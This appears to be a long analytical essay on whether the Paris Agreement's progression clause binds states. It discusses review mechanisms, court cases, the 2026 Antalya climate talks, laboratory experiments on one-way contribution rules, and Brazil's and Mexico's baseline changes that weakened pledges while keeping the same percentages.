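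Other governments then question the state in a session called the facilitative, multilateral consideration of progress. The session officially covers whether the state is carrying out its pledge, so a state on course for its 25% can report good progress. Mayer sees this session as the one real opportunity to challenge the lower target, because the parties left the format fairly loose. Any party can ask questions orally or in writing, so one could ask why the target fell. The state might object that the question is outside the session's scope, or it might feel pressed to answer. The record is public and the session could embarrass the government, but it cannot end in a finding that the pledge regressed.

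The compliance committee can act on certain procedural failures without waiting for a complaint. Rajamani reports that it has opened proceedings against 171 parties for failing to submit a pledge. That matches the number that missed the February 2025 deadline, so the committee evidently uses this power. But its rules forbid it to address "the content of the contributions". It therefore cannot act against the state that cut its target from 30% to 25% and filed on time, although it can open proceedings against a state that files an excellent pledge two months late.

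The remaining process is the global stocktake, which the parties decided would have no "individual Party focus". It therefore combines a state's weaker pledge with the other parties' pledges and reports on the total. The outcome then informs the state's next pledge "in a nationally determined manner".

Governments deliberately designed the system this way. Before Paris, negotiators had proposed reviewing each pledge in light of the ambition required, but according to Mayer they dismissed the idea in favour of an approach more deferential to sovereignty. Rajamani treats review as one of the things that determine a provision's legal strength, along with its content, wording and precision. She thinks the Court strengthened those three but could do nothing about review. She expects the opinion mainly to widen the gap between what the norm requires and what the Paris institutions can deliver.

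### Whether a duty needs a body to police it

Lawyers who regard progression as a duty can answer that a legal duty may exist even if nobody has the job of enforcing it. Both camps accept, for example, that the second sentence of Article 4.2 binds parties when it says they "shall pursue domestic mitigation measures". Yet the rule that stops the technical experts from judging a pledge also stops them from judging whether a state's domestic actions are adequate. If the lack of review made Article 4.3 a mere expectation, it would do the same to the duty in Article 4.2.

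This seems right, and it is consistent with Rajamani's own framework. She treats a treaty as either binding or not, and the legal strength of each provision as a matter of degree. The limits on review therefore cannot by themselves settle whether Article 4.3 binds. But they are evidence of what governments intended, because governments that refused to let anyone judge their pledges probably did not think they were accepting a strict duty about the content.

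Second, national courts can apply the standard where the Paris bodies cannot. Lima writes in an IISD commentary that negotiators "must now work within law, not around it". Rajamani gives two early examples of judges relying on the Court's opinion. In January 2026 a district court in The Hague found the Netherlands' climate policy unlawful because it did not make an equitable contribution to limiting warming to 1.5°C. Greenpeace and eight citizens of Bonaire, a Dutch island in the Caribbean, had brought the case. A Brazilian federal court had used the same threshold in August 2025 in a dispute over licences for coal-fired plants, but a higher court overturned that decision and a ruling on the merits is pending. Both courts took the temperature limit from the opinion, but neither found a pledge unlawful for failing to progress.

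Mayer, writing before the opinion, expected judges to be wary of choosing a numerical target themselves. In the 2019 Urgenda case, the Dutch Supreme Court had upheld an order requiring the government to cut emissions by 25% from 1990 levels by 2020. Courts elsewhere dismissed many similar claims, sometimes because they thought setting a target was not a judge's job. Claimants did better when they asked a court to hold a government to its own plans. France's Council of State, its highest administrative court, ordered further measures because the existing ones would not meet a target in French law. Germany's Constitutional Court found the country's medium-term policy inconsistent with its long-term aims.

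Mayer applies the same approach to pledges, using an invented country called Carbonland. Its expert committee recommends a carbon tax of 50 Carbonland dollars a tonne in 2020, rising by 5 a year. The government adopts the plan and pledges a rate of 75 by 2025. It then slows the increase to 1 a year and pledges 80 by 2030, although the committee reports that conditions now allow a more stringent tax. The second pledge is higher than the first, so it would pass a simple test of progression, but it is lower than the 100 that the original plan would have reached by 2030. A court could conclude that Carbonland had fallen short of its highest possible ambition, and probably of its due diligence duties, without making its own estimate.

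Mayer concedes that real policies are seldom as easy to compare as two tax rates, and that the test cannot detect when a state has always understated what it can do. The test also gives a cautious government a reason not to set up an expert committee. Still, it is one way Article 4.3 could matter in court even if Rajamani is right about "will".

### The talks on common features, and the Antalya conference

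Weak pledges would be easier to spot if governments agreed on what every pledge has to contain. Climate negotiators call this subject "features". Governments left it for later when they adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015, postponed it to 2024 in the 2018 rulebook, and postponed it again to 2026 when they met in Baku in 2024. They disagree about whether to have further guidance, whether it should cover only emission cuts or also adaptation and support, and which features it should list.

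Talks resumed in Antalya, Türkiye, in November 2026. Chatterjee (2026), in *Parties clash over 'features' of nationally determined contributions*, reported on them for Third World Network, which advocates for developing countries. The European Union, the United Kingdom, Canada and other rich states wanted future pledges to be quantifiable and comparable, and the small island states and the least developed countries also wanted additional features. The African Group, the Arab Group, India and the Like-Minded Developing Countries stressed that pledges are nationally determined and also cover adaptation and finance. China, speaking for the Like-Minded Developing Countries, said that the Paris Agreement already provides guidance and that the talks should only compile the features it contains. Egypt fairly objected that nobody had defined a pledge aligned with 1.5°C, and the Court's opinion does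 not answer that objection.

After four rounds of consultations, the two officials running the talks proposed continuing them a year later. Even that proposal failed, because various developing countries wanted to finish the talks in Antalya, while developed countries wanted to resume them in June 2027. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, report that the conference ended without consensus on features. Under Rule 16 of the draft rules of procedure, an unfinished item passes automatically to the next session's agenda.

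Countries also failed to agree on continuing the mitigation work programme, a forum on raising ambition and putting emission cuts into practice. In *Failure to agree on continuation of Mitigation Work Programme*, Chatterjee (2026) traces the dispute to a paragraph linking the forum to the global stocktake. Russia and the Arab Group rejected the text even though the paragraph included a commitment to respect the "nationally determined nature" of pledges.

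The conference also did not adopt a cover decision, the overall political statement that usually accompanies these meetings. According to Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026), governments were divided over whether to reaffirm their 2023 commitment to move away from fossil fuels. The European Union, Panama and the Marshall Islands were among those that objected to a draft that didn't mention fossil fuels explicitly, and Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) also names the United Kingdom. Chatterjee and Kung put most of the blame on the European Union. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*, sources in the conference presidency told reporters that Saudi Arabia had accepted a reference to fossil fuels before the EU raised objections about trade.

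The cover decision failed for reasons other than progression, so its failure is weak evidence that governments reject the norm. But it means that a second annual conference since the Court's opinion has passed without governments collectively endorsing the Court's reading. Individual governments have also said little about the opinion. When Rajamani checked in March 2026, only small island states had referred to it in their recent pledges. The features item returns in Addis Ababa in November 2027. If governments agree on a list there, they will have a little over two years to apply it before the 2030 pledges start to fall due.

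## The view that one-way rules weaken self-set pledges

Some economists who want deeper emission cuts think a norm like Article 4.3 could lead to smaller ones, however lawyers interpret the word "will". A government that can never lower a pledge has a reason to make the first one small. Gallier and Sturm (2020), in *The Ratchet Effect in Social Dilemmas*, trace the idea to a 1957 book about Soviet factory managers. Planners used past output to set future targets, so a manager who had an unusually good year could expect a harder target the next year and had a reason to limit output.

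### A worked example

Suppose a government is writing its first pledge and doesn't yet know how far it can cut emissions. The largest feasible cut is equally likely to be 20% or 40%, depending on how quickly clean technology gets cheaper. The government will find out which before the next round.

Suppose the most a government can deliver is equally likely to be 20% or 40%, and it will learn which in five years. If it is free to revise its pledge, it opens at 30%, the average of the two, and moves to 20% or 40% once it knows. Under a no-backsliding rule, opening at 30% is riskier, because half the time the government would be stuck in every later round with a pledge ten points beyond what it can deliver. If it fears overcommitting, it opens at 20%, the one level it is sure to manage, and goes up to 40% later if it can. From the second round on, its pledge is the same as it would have been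 without the rule, so the rule only lowers the first pledge by ten points.

A strict progression rule would push first pledges even lower. A government that first pledged 20% and then learned that 20% was its limit could not raise its next pledge, so a cautious government would start below 20%.

The rule becomes useful when a later government wants to weaken the pledge. Suppose a new government might take office before the third round and would cut the pledge to 10% if allowed.

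| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3, same policy | Round 3, new government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free to revise | 30% | 20% or 40% | 20% or 40% | 10% |
| May not fall | 20% | 20% or 40% | 20% or 40% | 20% or 40% |

If the new government takes office, the rule keeps the third pledge at 30% on average instead of 10%, a gain of 20 points. The loss in the first round was 10 points. If *p* is the chance of such a government and *n* is the number of rounds in which it would write the pledge, the expected gain exceeds the loss when 20 × *p* × *n* is greater than 10. The chance therefore has to be above one in two if the government writes one pledge, or above one in four if it writes two.

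The timing of the change in government also matters. If the new government arrived in the second round, before anyone had raised the pledge, the rule would hold it only to the cautious opening pledge of 20%. The gain would then be ten points, and over a single round the rule could at best break even.

These calculations count pledges, and the rule looks better if one counts actual cuts. A 30% pledge brings only a 20% cut when 20% is all the country can do, so the average loss in the first round is five points. But early cuts prevent more warming than later ones, which makes each of those points more valuable. The example also leaves out that a government expecting a hostile successor may want to make a high first pledge to bind that successor.

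The table omits the assumption I would worry about most, that the new government obeys the rule. If it would ignore the rule half the time, the expected gain halves, and the rule would break even against a government that writes one pledge only if that government were certain to take office. Careful governments might make low first pledges because they take the rule seriously, while the governments it was meant to restrain lower their pledges anyway. The example also assumes that a higher number is always better, but a one-way rule on AI policy could lock in a mistake.

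### What players did in the laboratory

Gallier and Sturm tested one-way rules in 2019 with 340 participants at the University of Magdeburg. They used a public-goods game, in which each player divides money between a private account and a common pot that benefits everyone. The group earns most if everyone gives generously, but each player earns most by giving little and benefiting from what the others give.

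The players formed 85 groups of four. In each of five periods, every player received 100 units of money. A purely selfish player would give 15 of them, while the group would earn most if everyone gave 90. Each group played this five-period game five times. In 30 groups, players could change their contributions freely. In 28, they could not give less than in the period before, which corresponds to no-backsliding, and in 27 they had to give more, which corresponds to progression. Gallier and Sturm scored cooperation from 0%, for giving 15, to 100%, for giving 90.

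| Rule | First period | Last period | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free to revise | 49% | 29% | 40% |
| May not fall | 11% | 32% | 22% |
| Must rise | 10% | 30% | 20% |

Contributions rose throughout the game under both one-way rules, but cooperation still averaged little more than half that of the groups without such a rule. Under standard theory, the totals should not have differed, because a selfish player would give about 75 units over the five periods under any of the rules.

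The players' motive differed slightly from the one in the worked example. They knew exactly what each contribution would cost them, so they had no reason to fear promising something infeasible, but they didn't know how much the other three would give. A player in a free group who gives more than the others can cut back in the next period, but under a one-way rule she has to keep giving while they take advantage of her.

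The players' later choices fit this explanation. Under the one-way rules, players who had given more than the rest of their group in one game cooperated less in the next, by about seven points where contributions could not fall and nine where they had to rise. In the free groups, the drop was under one point and could have been chance. Gallier and Sturm did not vary the players' fear directly, so this evidence about the cause is only suggestive. The evidence that players opened low is much stronger. A real government worries about both its own costs and other countries, and both worries push it toward a low first pledge.

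Gallier, Ockenfels and Sturm (2024), in *More frequent commitments promote cooperation, ratcheting does not*, reported a less damaging result. Their 368 participants, in 92 groups, played online for five rounds. Among groups that made one decision per round, those under a no-backsliding rule started at 20.9 units out of 100, compared with 46.4 for those without it. By the fifth round, groups with the rule were at 35.6 and groups without it at 11.1. Over the whole game, groups with the rule averaged 28.7 and groups without it 31.5, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

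The one-way groups again opened low, but they showed no clear overall loss. The researchers had chosen their sample size to detect a different effect, so they could have missed a modest loss. Their participants also played the game only once, and in the 2019 experiment the damage was smallest in the first of the five games. But the one-way groups finished well ahead, so a longer game might have favoured the rule, for the same reason that a long-lasting hostile government favours it in the worked example.

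A simulation by Gallier and colleagues helps explain the near tie. Half of the artificial players never gave anything, and the other half adjusted to what their group gave. The one-way rule raised total contributions when the cooperative players opened above about 41% of what they would have given without it, and lowered the total when they opened below that level. Human groups under the rule opened at about 45% of the level of groups without it, close to the simulated threshold.

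When players made five smaller decisions in each round, average contributions roughly doubled, to 59.5 units without the one-way rule and 58.4 with it. Small steps let a player test the others at little risk before giving more.

This may also explain why two older experiments, by Dorsey in 1992 and Kurzban and colleagues in 2001, found instead that players gave more when they could only raise their pledges. As Gallier and Sturm point out, those players could adjust their pledges in real time while watching the others, and nobody had to carry a pledge over into the next period. Governments that write a pledge every five years and then live with it are much more like the players in the slow games.

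### Giving everyone a floor

If players start with low contributions because they fear free-riders, a guarantee that everyone will give something ought to raise those first contributions. Alt, Gallier and colleagues tested such a guarantee in *Collective minimum contributions to counteract the ratchet effect* (2022). Before the first period, each of the four players proposed a minimum contribution, and the lowest proposal became the minimum for the whole group. The no-backsliding rule applied from the second period on.

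When the minimum was binding, a player could safely propose a high one. If the others agreed, everyone had to give at least that much, and if one of them proposed less, the lower minimum applied to all. Cooperation averaged 49%, against 24.5% under the one-way rule alone. By the last of the five games, the figures were 55% and 19%. Groups with a binding minimum also did about 11 points better than groups with no rule, though the statistical evidence for that difference is weaker.

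When players were free to ignore the minimum, it had no significant effect over the whole experiment. Cooperation in these groups began well, at 49% in the first game, but declined as players saw others give less than the agreed minimum. For each member who fell short, the group set the next game's minimum about eight points lower. The reaction came from players who had complied at first.

The experiment is weaker as confirmation that one-way rules do harm, because 57 of its 116 groups came from Gallier and Sturm's earlier experiment. The new sessions included few groups under the one-way rule or free choice, and in those sessions alone the difference between the two conditions was not statistically significant.

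Alt and colleagues find it hard to imagine sovereign states accepting a binding minimum. I think they are right, at least about the Paris process, where the compliance committee may not consider the content of a pledge. A non-binding minimum is easier to agree on, but it is the version that failed. Gallier and Sturm would prefer a reciprocal commitment, in which countries put a price on carbon if others do the same, but they did not test one.

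Climate negotiators have also devised a less demanding remedy, the "Dynamic Contribution Cycle" described in *From contribution framework to ambition mechanism*. At the start of each ten-year cycle, a country would formally record its pledge for the first five years and only announce one for the next five. It could raise the announced pledge before recording it. In the worked example, a government could record 20% now, announce 30% for later, and settle on 20% or 40% once it knew what was feasible. This works only if the country may also lower the announced pledge. If other governments treated the announcement as a minimum, the cautious government would announce 20%.

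### Why states might behave differently

Gallier and Sturm acknowledge that their game leaves out much of climate politics. They imposed the rules on the players, whereas governments negotiate their own. The players were identical and anonymous, and they could not talk to each other, leave the game or break the rules.

In the Paris process, a government can file a weaker pledge and accept the criticism. The less a government believes that Article 4.3 binds it, the less it has to fear from making an ambitious first pledge. The strategic objection therefore applies more strongly to the duty that Voigt and colleagues defend than to the expectation that Rajamani describes. But a looser norm also does less to stop a later government from cutting the pledge to 10%.

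Reputation is the most obvious thing missing from these games. A rich country might open with a higher pledge than the worked example suggests, because a weak one may draw criticism from allies and voters. *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2016) tested a simple version of this pressure with 195 students in 39 groups of five. Each player had 20 poker chips, some cheap to give up and some expensive. If a group contributed 50 chips or fewer, every member lost 20 euros, and each chip above 50 reduced the risk of that loss. The players chose a group target, announced individual pledges and then contributed in two stages.

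In three of the four versions, players also graded one another's behaviour before contributing, halfway through or at the end, depending on the version. The grades did not affect earnings. This review raised pledges in all three versions, though the evidence was weak in some comparisons. It had less effect on contributions. In the most successful version, where the grades came at the end, contributions were 19% higher than without review, but the difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.112). The average risk of the 20-euro loss fell from 84% to 62%.

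The experiment had one round of pledges and no one-way rule, so it cannot show whether review would cancel the ratchet effect. It does suggest that peer pressure can raise an opening pledge. But among players who had contributed the same amount, those who had pledged more received worse grades at the end. A government that expects critics to compare its results with its pledges therefore has another reason to pledge little.

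Domestic politics could likewise push in either direction. Keohane and Oppenheimer (2016), in *Paris*, expect the agreement's impact to depend on whether groups that favour climate action can use it as leverage at home. They call this a "two-level game" because governments deal with other states and their own citizens at the same time. Such groups could press for a stronger opening pledge and resist a later attempt to weaken it. The students in the laboratory faced no such pressure. But a finance ministry that expects campaigners to take the pledge to court may insist on a weaker one from the start.

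Another reply is that starting with low pledges may be sensible. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1960 that parties who don't trust each other should make small commitments in sequence, each depending on how the others respond. On this view, a weak first round limits the damage if others cheat, and if the round succeeds, the next pledge is safer. The frequent-decision games support this view. The slow games support it less, because contributions under the one-way rules started low and grew, but never reached the starting levels of the groups not bound by them.

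Whether five-yearly pledges can build trust in this way depends on how governments respond to each other. Sælen (2020), in *Under What Conditions Will the Paris Process Produce a Cycle*, modelled the Paris process as reciprocal cooperation among states. The model varies how willing governments are to raise their pledges in response to what others promise and deliver, how well they comply, and how far they trust the results of the review. These factors are more useful to ask about than whether pledges can only go up. A government that sees others keep their promises has a reason to raise its next pledge even without a rule, while one that distrusts the review may dismiss other countries' progress as propaganda. If others cheat, a one-way rule allows a government to refuse to go further but not to lower its own pledge in response.

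### Whether governments have opened low on purpose

No one seems to have documented a government that pledged less than it otherwise would have because it could not lower the pledge later. The nearest field evidence is about companies. Gallier and Sturm cite a 2018 study by Amano and Ohashi of a Japanese energy-efficiency programme for televisions. The programme required sets sold in a future target year to be at least as efficient as the best one sold in an earlier base year. Manufacturers held back efficiency so that they could keep selling less efficient sets. This resembles the concern about national pledges, but the manufacturers faced a regulation with a precise standard, while Article 4.3 has neither a formula nor a regulator.

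Weak first pledges are not good evidence for this view either, because they have too many other explanations. Governments wrote the first round before the Paris text was final, so the progression clause could have influenced them only to the extent that they expected it. Keohane and Oppenheimer warned in 2016 that many governments would be tempted to limit what they proposed by using the agreement's vagueness and the discretion it gave them. That temptation would exist even without a rule against lowering a pledge.

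*A Strategy for International Climate Negotiations*, an undated web page that argues against pledge-and-review, claims that China's coal use had almost stopped growing by 2014 because of smog, and that the government simply wrote this change into its first pledge. If so, the pledge required little extra effort, but that would not show that Chinese officials had held something back for later rounds. It is just as hard to tell why a country beats its target easily, since officials may have understated what they could do or may have been surprised by the falling price of solar panels.

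The record of targets since 2015 can show whether pledges rose, but not whether they would have started higher without the norm. In Gallier and Sturm's experiment, contributions rose steadily in the same groups that gave less overall. Better evidence would come from inside a government, such as a cabinet paper that listed a range of feasible targets and recommended the lowest because ministers could not reduce it later. Interviews with the officials who drafted several countries' pledges might also help, although few would be keen to admit that they had set a target low for this reason.

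## How Brazil and Mexico weakened pledges that looked unchanged

In December 2020 Brazil and Mexico each filed an updated pledge that kept its 2015 percentages but raised the baseline, so each could emit more in 2030 than it had first promised and still meet its target. A pledge weakened later should be easier to spot than one set low from the start, but only if the baseline stays the same.

The emissions limit set by a percentage cut depends on the baseline. The limit equals the baseline multiplied by one minus the cut, so if the baseline rises by a third and the cut stays the same, the limit also rises by a third. Brazil's baseline was an estimate of its 2005 emissions, and Mexico's was a business-as-usual projection for 2030.

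### Brazil's four versions of one target

President Dilma Rousseff presented Brazil's first pledge at the United Nations in September 2015. Brazil would cut its emissions to 37% below the 2005 level by 2025, with an "indicative" target of 43% by 2030. An attachment converted these percentages into tonnes, with emissions falling from 2.1 billion in 2005 to 1.3 billion in 2025 and 1.2 billion in 2030.

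The World Resources Institute, in *A Closer Look at Brazil's New Climate Plan (INDC)*, welcomed the pledge as the first from a major developing country for an absolute reduction from a base year. But the target was fairly easy. The French think tank IDDRI pointed out that Brazil had emitted 1.203 billion tonnes in 2012, so the pledge amounted to keeping emissions roughly level.

The 2020 update, filed under President Jair Bolsonaro, confirmed the 37% cut for 2025 and made the 43% cut for 2030 a full commitment. But it took its 2005 baseline from a newer national inventory, which put that year's emissions at about 2.8 billion tonnes. It also left out the tonnages for 2025 and 2030, so readers had to find the inventory and calculate the limits themselves. Two days after Brazil submitted the pledge, Observatório do Clima (2020), a Brazilian network of environmental groups, calculated in *NDC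 and the carbon trick maneuver* that the limit for 2030 had risen by about 400 million tonnes and the limit for 2025 by 460 million. The new 2030 limit of 1.6 billion tonnes was almost the same as the network's estimate of Brazil's actual emissions in 2019, so the country could meet its target by keeping emissions at about that level.

In April 2022 the same government raised the 2030 cut to 50% and switched to an even newer inventory, which put 2005 emissions at 2.56 billion tonnes and the 2030 target at 1.28 billion. *Brazil country snapshot* puts the excess over the 2015 promise at 73 million tonnes. This version may be the most misleading of the four, because the headline cut had risen by seven percentage points and the pledge was still weaker than the original. For 2025, Política por Inteiro (2022), a Brazilian policy-monitoring project, counted a larger increase of 314 million tonnes,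 which is about what a 37% cut gives on the new baseline.

After another change of government, a committee of 18 ministries decided in September 2023 to return to the 2015 level, as Maisonnave (2023) reported in *Brazil restores stricter climate goals weakened under former administration*. This time Brazil wrote the pledge in tonnes, with limits of 1.32 billion for 2025 and 1.2 billion for 2030, and gave the percentages only as equivalents.

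| Filed | Emissions in 2005 (billion tonnes) | Cut by 2030 | Limit in 2030 (billion tonnes) | Extra tonnes compared with 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 2.10 | 43% | 1.20 | – |
| 2020 | 2.84 | 43% | 1.62 | about 400 million |
| 2022 | 2.56 | 50% | 1.28 | 73 million |
| 2023 | 2.56 | 53.1% | 1.20 | none |

The first and last rows have the same emissions limit, although the percentage cut is ten percentage points larger in 2023. According to the Talanoa Institute's *Brazilian NDC with corrected targets for 2025 and 2030* (2023), the higher percentage comes from the newer inventory, not from greater effort. The 2023 pledge therefore reversed the backsliding but did not go beyond the 2015 pledge.

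### The defence that inventories improve

The Brazilian government was open about its new baseline in 2020, naming the inventory and warning that it might recalculate the 2005 figure again "due to methodological improvements applicable to the inventories". Under the Paris rulebook, each party should say when it may update such reference values, so updates are expected. Observatório do Clima, which accused the government of an accounting trick, agreed that changes of method are normal and that targets should use the latest inventory.

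The revision also had a genuine reason. La Rovere, Prolo and Borges (2021), in *Scientific and legal analysis of the new Brazilian nationally determined contribution (NDC)*, explain that satellites show how much forest people have cleared but not how much carbon it held. Researchers must estimate the carbon from forest surveys that cover a small part of the country and from aerial surveys that are sometimes very old. When they improved those estimates, the 2005 total rose by about 700 million tonnes.

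This explains why the baseline changed but not why the percentage stayed the same. Observatório do Clima calculated that Brazil would have had to raise the 2030 cut to 57% to keep the emissions limit it had announced in 2015.

A defender of the government could reply that 1.2 billion tonnes in the old accounts is not equivalent to 1.2 billion in the new ones. If the new accounts assign more carbon to each cleared hectare, recorded emissions will be higher in 2030 as well as in 2005, even under the same forest policy. That is a fair point, and some invented figures show how far it holds.

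Suppose the old 2005 total of 2,100 million tonnes consisted of 1,200 million from clearing forest and 900 million from everything else. The new method raises the forest part to 1,900 million and the total to 2,800 million. If the government had planned to emit 1,200 million tonnes in 2030, with 100 million of that from clearing, the new method would raise those 100 million to about 160 million. The same plan would then come to 1,260 million, which is 55% below the new 2005 total. Keeping the cut at 43% would allow 1,600 million.

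Keeping the 43% would carry the pledge over correctly only if clearing made up the same share of emissions in 2030 as in 2005. The 2015 pledge's measures included ending illegal deforestation in the Amazon by 2030 and offsetting emissions from legal clearing. A government planning this must have expected the share to fall sharply. So the defence could justify a limit somewhat above 1.2 billion tonnes, but hardly one of 1.6 billion.

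The dates also weaken the defence. Brazil sent the inventory with the higher 2005 figure to the UN in April 2016, five months before it ratified the Paris Agreement without changing its 2015 pledge. By December 2020 that figure was more than four years old, and the next inventory, published in January 2021, gave a lower estimate for 2005. If the government had waited a month and kept the 43%, its 2030 limit would have been about 1.46 billion tonnes, still some 260 million tonnes too high to match the 2015 pledge.

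### Whether the 2020 pledge had to progress

Brazil also had a legal argument. It called its 2020 document a "new first" pledge, and the progression clause, Article 4.3, applies to "successive" pledges. La Rovere and colleagues read the label as an attempt to avoid the clause. Every other country that had a 2025 target and filed again in 2020 submitted a second pledge aimed at 2030.

In the same document, Brazil claimed that its pledge had progressed, because a 43% cut by 2030 was six points more than a 37% cut by 2025. This compares two different years, and a country whose emissions are already falling would pass such a test without trying any harder. La Rovere and colleagues add that the label would not have helped Brazil. If the 2020 document was not a successive pledge, it was an adjustment to an existing one. Article 4.11 of the Paris Agreement lets a party adjust its pledge at any time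 in order to raise its ambition, and they read this as allowing only upward adjustments.

The government's best argument was that the 2030 target had been only indicative in 2015, so Brazil had made no earlier commitment for that year that it could weaken. That argument doesn't apply to 2025, because the 37% target for that year was a full commitment from the start. The emissions it allowed rose from 1.3 billion tonnes to 1.76 billion, and Observatório do Clima therefore based its charge of a breach on the 2025 figure.

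If Brazil had only ever promised percentages, its pledge would have had no fixed content, and other governments could not have relied on it. That reading is another possible defence of Brazil, because the 2015 tonnages appeared in an attachment that was "for clarification purposes only". Under it, the 43% target would have meant 1.2 billion tonnes in 2015, 1.6 billion with the next inventory and 1.46 billion with the one after that, without any minister deciding to do more or less about emissions.

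### Mexico's raised forecast

In 2015, Mexico pledged to bring its 2030 emissions to 22% below a business-as-usual projection, or 36% below with international support. Climate Change Laws of the World, a database of climate laws and court cases, and the UN-backed legal portal InforMEA wrongly describe the 22% as a cut from 2000 levels. *Mexico*, by Climate Action Tracker, an independent scientific project that rates national climate pledges, shows that the year 2000 belongs to a separate Mexican goal, a 50% cut by 2050. The error matters because the dispute was about the projection, and a reader who thinks the baseline was the year 2000 cannot see what Mexico changed.

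In its December 2020 update, Mexico kept both percentages but raised the emissions projection they applied to. Greenpeace estimated that this allowed an extra 14 million tonnes in 2030. Since a 22% cut sets the limit at 78% of the projection, that estimate implies a rise of about 18 million tonnes in the projection. Climate Action Tracker estimates the original limit at 757 million tonnes, excluding forestry. Mexico therefore raised its limit by about 2%, compared with about a third for Brazil.

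The method of revision deserves more suspicion than the number of tonnes involved. Brazil's 2005 emissions actually occurred, so better data should bring the estimate closer to the true figure. Mexico's baseline is a forecast of 2030 emissions if the country adopts no new climate policy. Since that scenario will never happen, no measurement can show that the forecast was wrong. Officials can loosen the target by assuming somewhat faster growth or dirtier power stations. A government can also benefit from such a forecast without changing it. If the economy grows more slowly than forecast, emissions fall below the projection and the country achieves part of its promised cut without any climate policy.

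The update also dropped two goals in the earlier plans that were unrelated to the projection, the 2026 emissions peak and the 50% cut by 2050. A 2030 target constrains only one year, and these goals had given some indication of the path of emissions before and after it. Climate Action Tracker's *CAT Climate Target Update Tracker* found that Brazil's 2020 update also dropped any mention of ending illegal deforestation, restoring forests or improving the management of native forests.

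### Greenpeace's case in the Mexican courts

Greenpeace sued the president, the environment ministry and several climate bodies on 9 March 2021. It brought an *amparo*, a Mexican legal action that lets people challenge official acts that violate their constitutional rights. It argued that the weaker pledge violated the right to a healthy environment and the human rights principle of non-regression.

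The claim also had a basis in Mexican statute. AIDA, an environmental law organisation that filed a brief supporting Greenpeace, explains it in *Mexico's climate commitments lack ambition* (2021). The General Law on Climate Change treats the Paris pledge as an instrument of national climate policy and requires the goals of that policy to be progressive over time. A Mexican judge could therefore ask whether the pledge had gone backwards without first deciding what "will" means in Article 4.3.

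In July 2021 a judge ruled against Greenpeace, which appealed. The appeal court was separately considering whether to suspend the 2020 pledge while the case went on, but the lower court failed to tell it about the ruling. In September the appeal court, still unaware of the ruling, suspended the pledge because it found the pledge's emissions commitments regressive, and put the 2015 commitments back in force.

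The court's suspension was temporary, though it lasted more than a year. Climate Action Tracker, however, said that the court had revoked the target and described this as a victory for Greenpeace. According to Dialogue Earth's *COP27*, the suspension also covered the new commitments on adapting to climate change. This was more than Greenpeace had wanted, and it asked the court to clarify the point. The suspension did not require the government to write a better pledge, but a Greenpeace campaigner told Dialogue Earth that reworking the pledge was a more realistic hope than waiting for a ruling.

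Mexico did file a replacement on 17 November 2022, with a new unconditional cut that the government put at 35%. If that cut applies to the raised projection, the limit for 2030 is roughly 640 million tonnes, about 115 million below the 2015 limit on Climate Action Tracker's figures. A cut of about 23.4% from that projection would have been enough to match the 2015 limit.

Four weeks later, on 15 December, the appeal court dismissed the case. It held that Greenpeace had not produced enough evidence to show that the 2020 pledge was regressive, or that it would let Mexico emit up to 14 million more tonnes. The same court had called the pledge regressive fifteen months earlier. The two decisions can be consistent, because courts usually require less proof to suspend something temporarily than to decide a case. But Greenpeace lost despite having an unchanged percentage, a higher forecast and a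 statute that required progress, which suggests that even a no-backsliding norm is hard to litigate.

The suit's effect is unclear. Mexico strengthened its pledge while the suspension was in force, and the litigation may have pushed the government to do so. Diplomatic pressure is another plausible explanation, because Mexico had told a meeting of major economies in June 2022 that it intended to submit a stronger target before that year's climate conference.

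### Tests that would have caught the changes

The quickest check is to compare the tonnes of emissions each pledge allows in the same year, rather than the percentages. This would have shown the weakening in Brazil's 2020 and 2022 pledges, and in Mexico's 2020 pledge if Greenpeace's figure is right. It requires governments to state the tonnes, which Brazil stopped doing in 2020. It can also wrongly suggest that a pledge has weakened, because an improved inventory may raise a country's recorded emissions even when its plans haven't changed.

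Conversion factors can cause the same problem. Inventories express methane and other gases as the amount of carbon dioxide that would have a comparable effect, and scientists revise these factors. La Rovere and colleagues note that a tonne of methane first counted as 21 tonnes of carbon dioxide, then 25, and now 28. The choice of measure can matter even more than the revisions. Brazil's latest figure for its 2005 emissions is 2.56 billion tonnes if gases are compared by the warming they cause over time, but 2.06 billion if they are compared by their effect on temperature at a later date. A reviewer who overlooked a change of measure could mistake it for a cut of half a billion tonnes.

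Another approach is to freeze the baseline, so that a government states it in tonnes at the start and keeps it until the target year. Such a rule for writing pledges would have prevented what Brazil and Mexico did in 2020, but it works badly for checking pledges afterwards. Someone who applied Brazil's 50% cut of 2022 to the original baseline of 2.1 billion tonnes would get a limit of 1.05 billion and wrongly conclude that Brazil had become much more ambitious. Freezing also causes a problem when the baseline is a past year. Brazil would count its current emissions by the new method but compare them with a 2005 figure that its own scientists had rejected. The problem is smaller for a forecast like Mexico's, since there is no true value to get closer to.

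The most reliable check is to restate the old pledge in the new accounts and compare it with the new pledge. In the simplest version of this check, a reviewer keeps the old limit fixed and calculates the percentage cut it would represent from the new baseline. La Rovere and colleagues argue that a change of method calls for recalculating the whole series of emissions, not just the base year.

| Pledge | Cut in the new pledge | Old limit as a cut from the new baseline | Compared with 2015 |
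|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil, 2020 | 43% | about 57% | weaker |
| Brazil, 2022 | 50% | 53% | weaker |
| Brazil, 2023 | 53% | 53% | level |
| Mexico, 2020 | 22% | about 23.4% | weaker |

The Mexican row depends on the 14 million tonnes that the court found unproven. For Brazil, a full restatement would also adjust the old limit for the new estimates of forest carbon, as in the invented example above. That could lower the required cut by a few points. The verdict on the 2020 pledge, which missed by fourteen points, would stay the same, but the verdict on the 2022 pledge, which missed by three, might change. To settle the 2022 case, a reviewer would need to know how much deforestation the government had assumed for 2030, and the 2015 pledge did not give that figure in tonnes.

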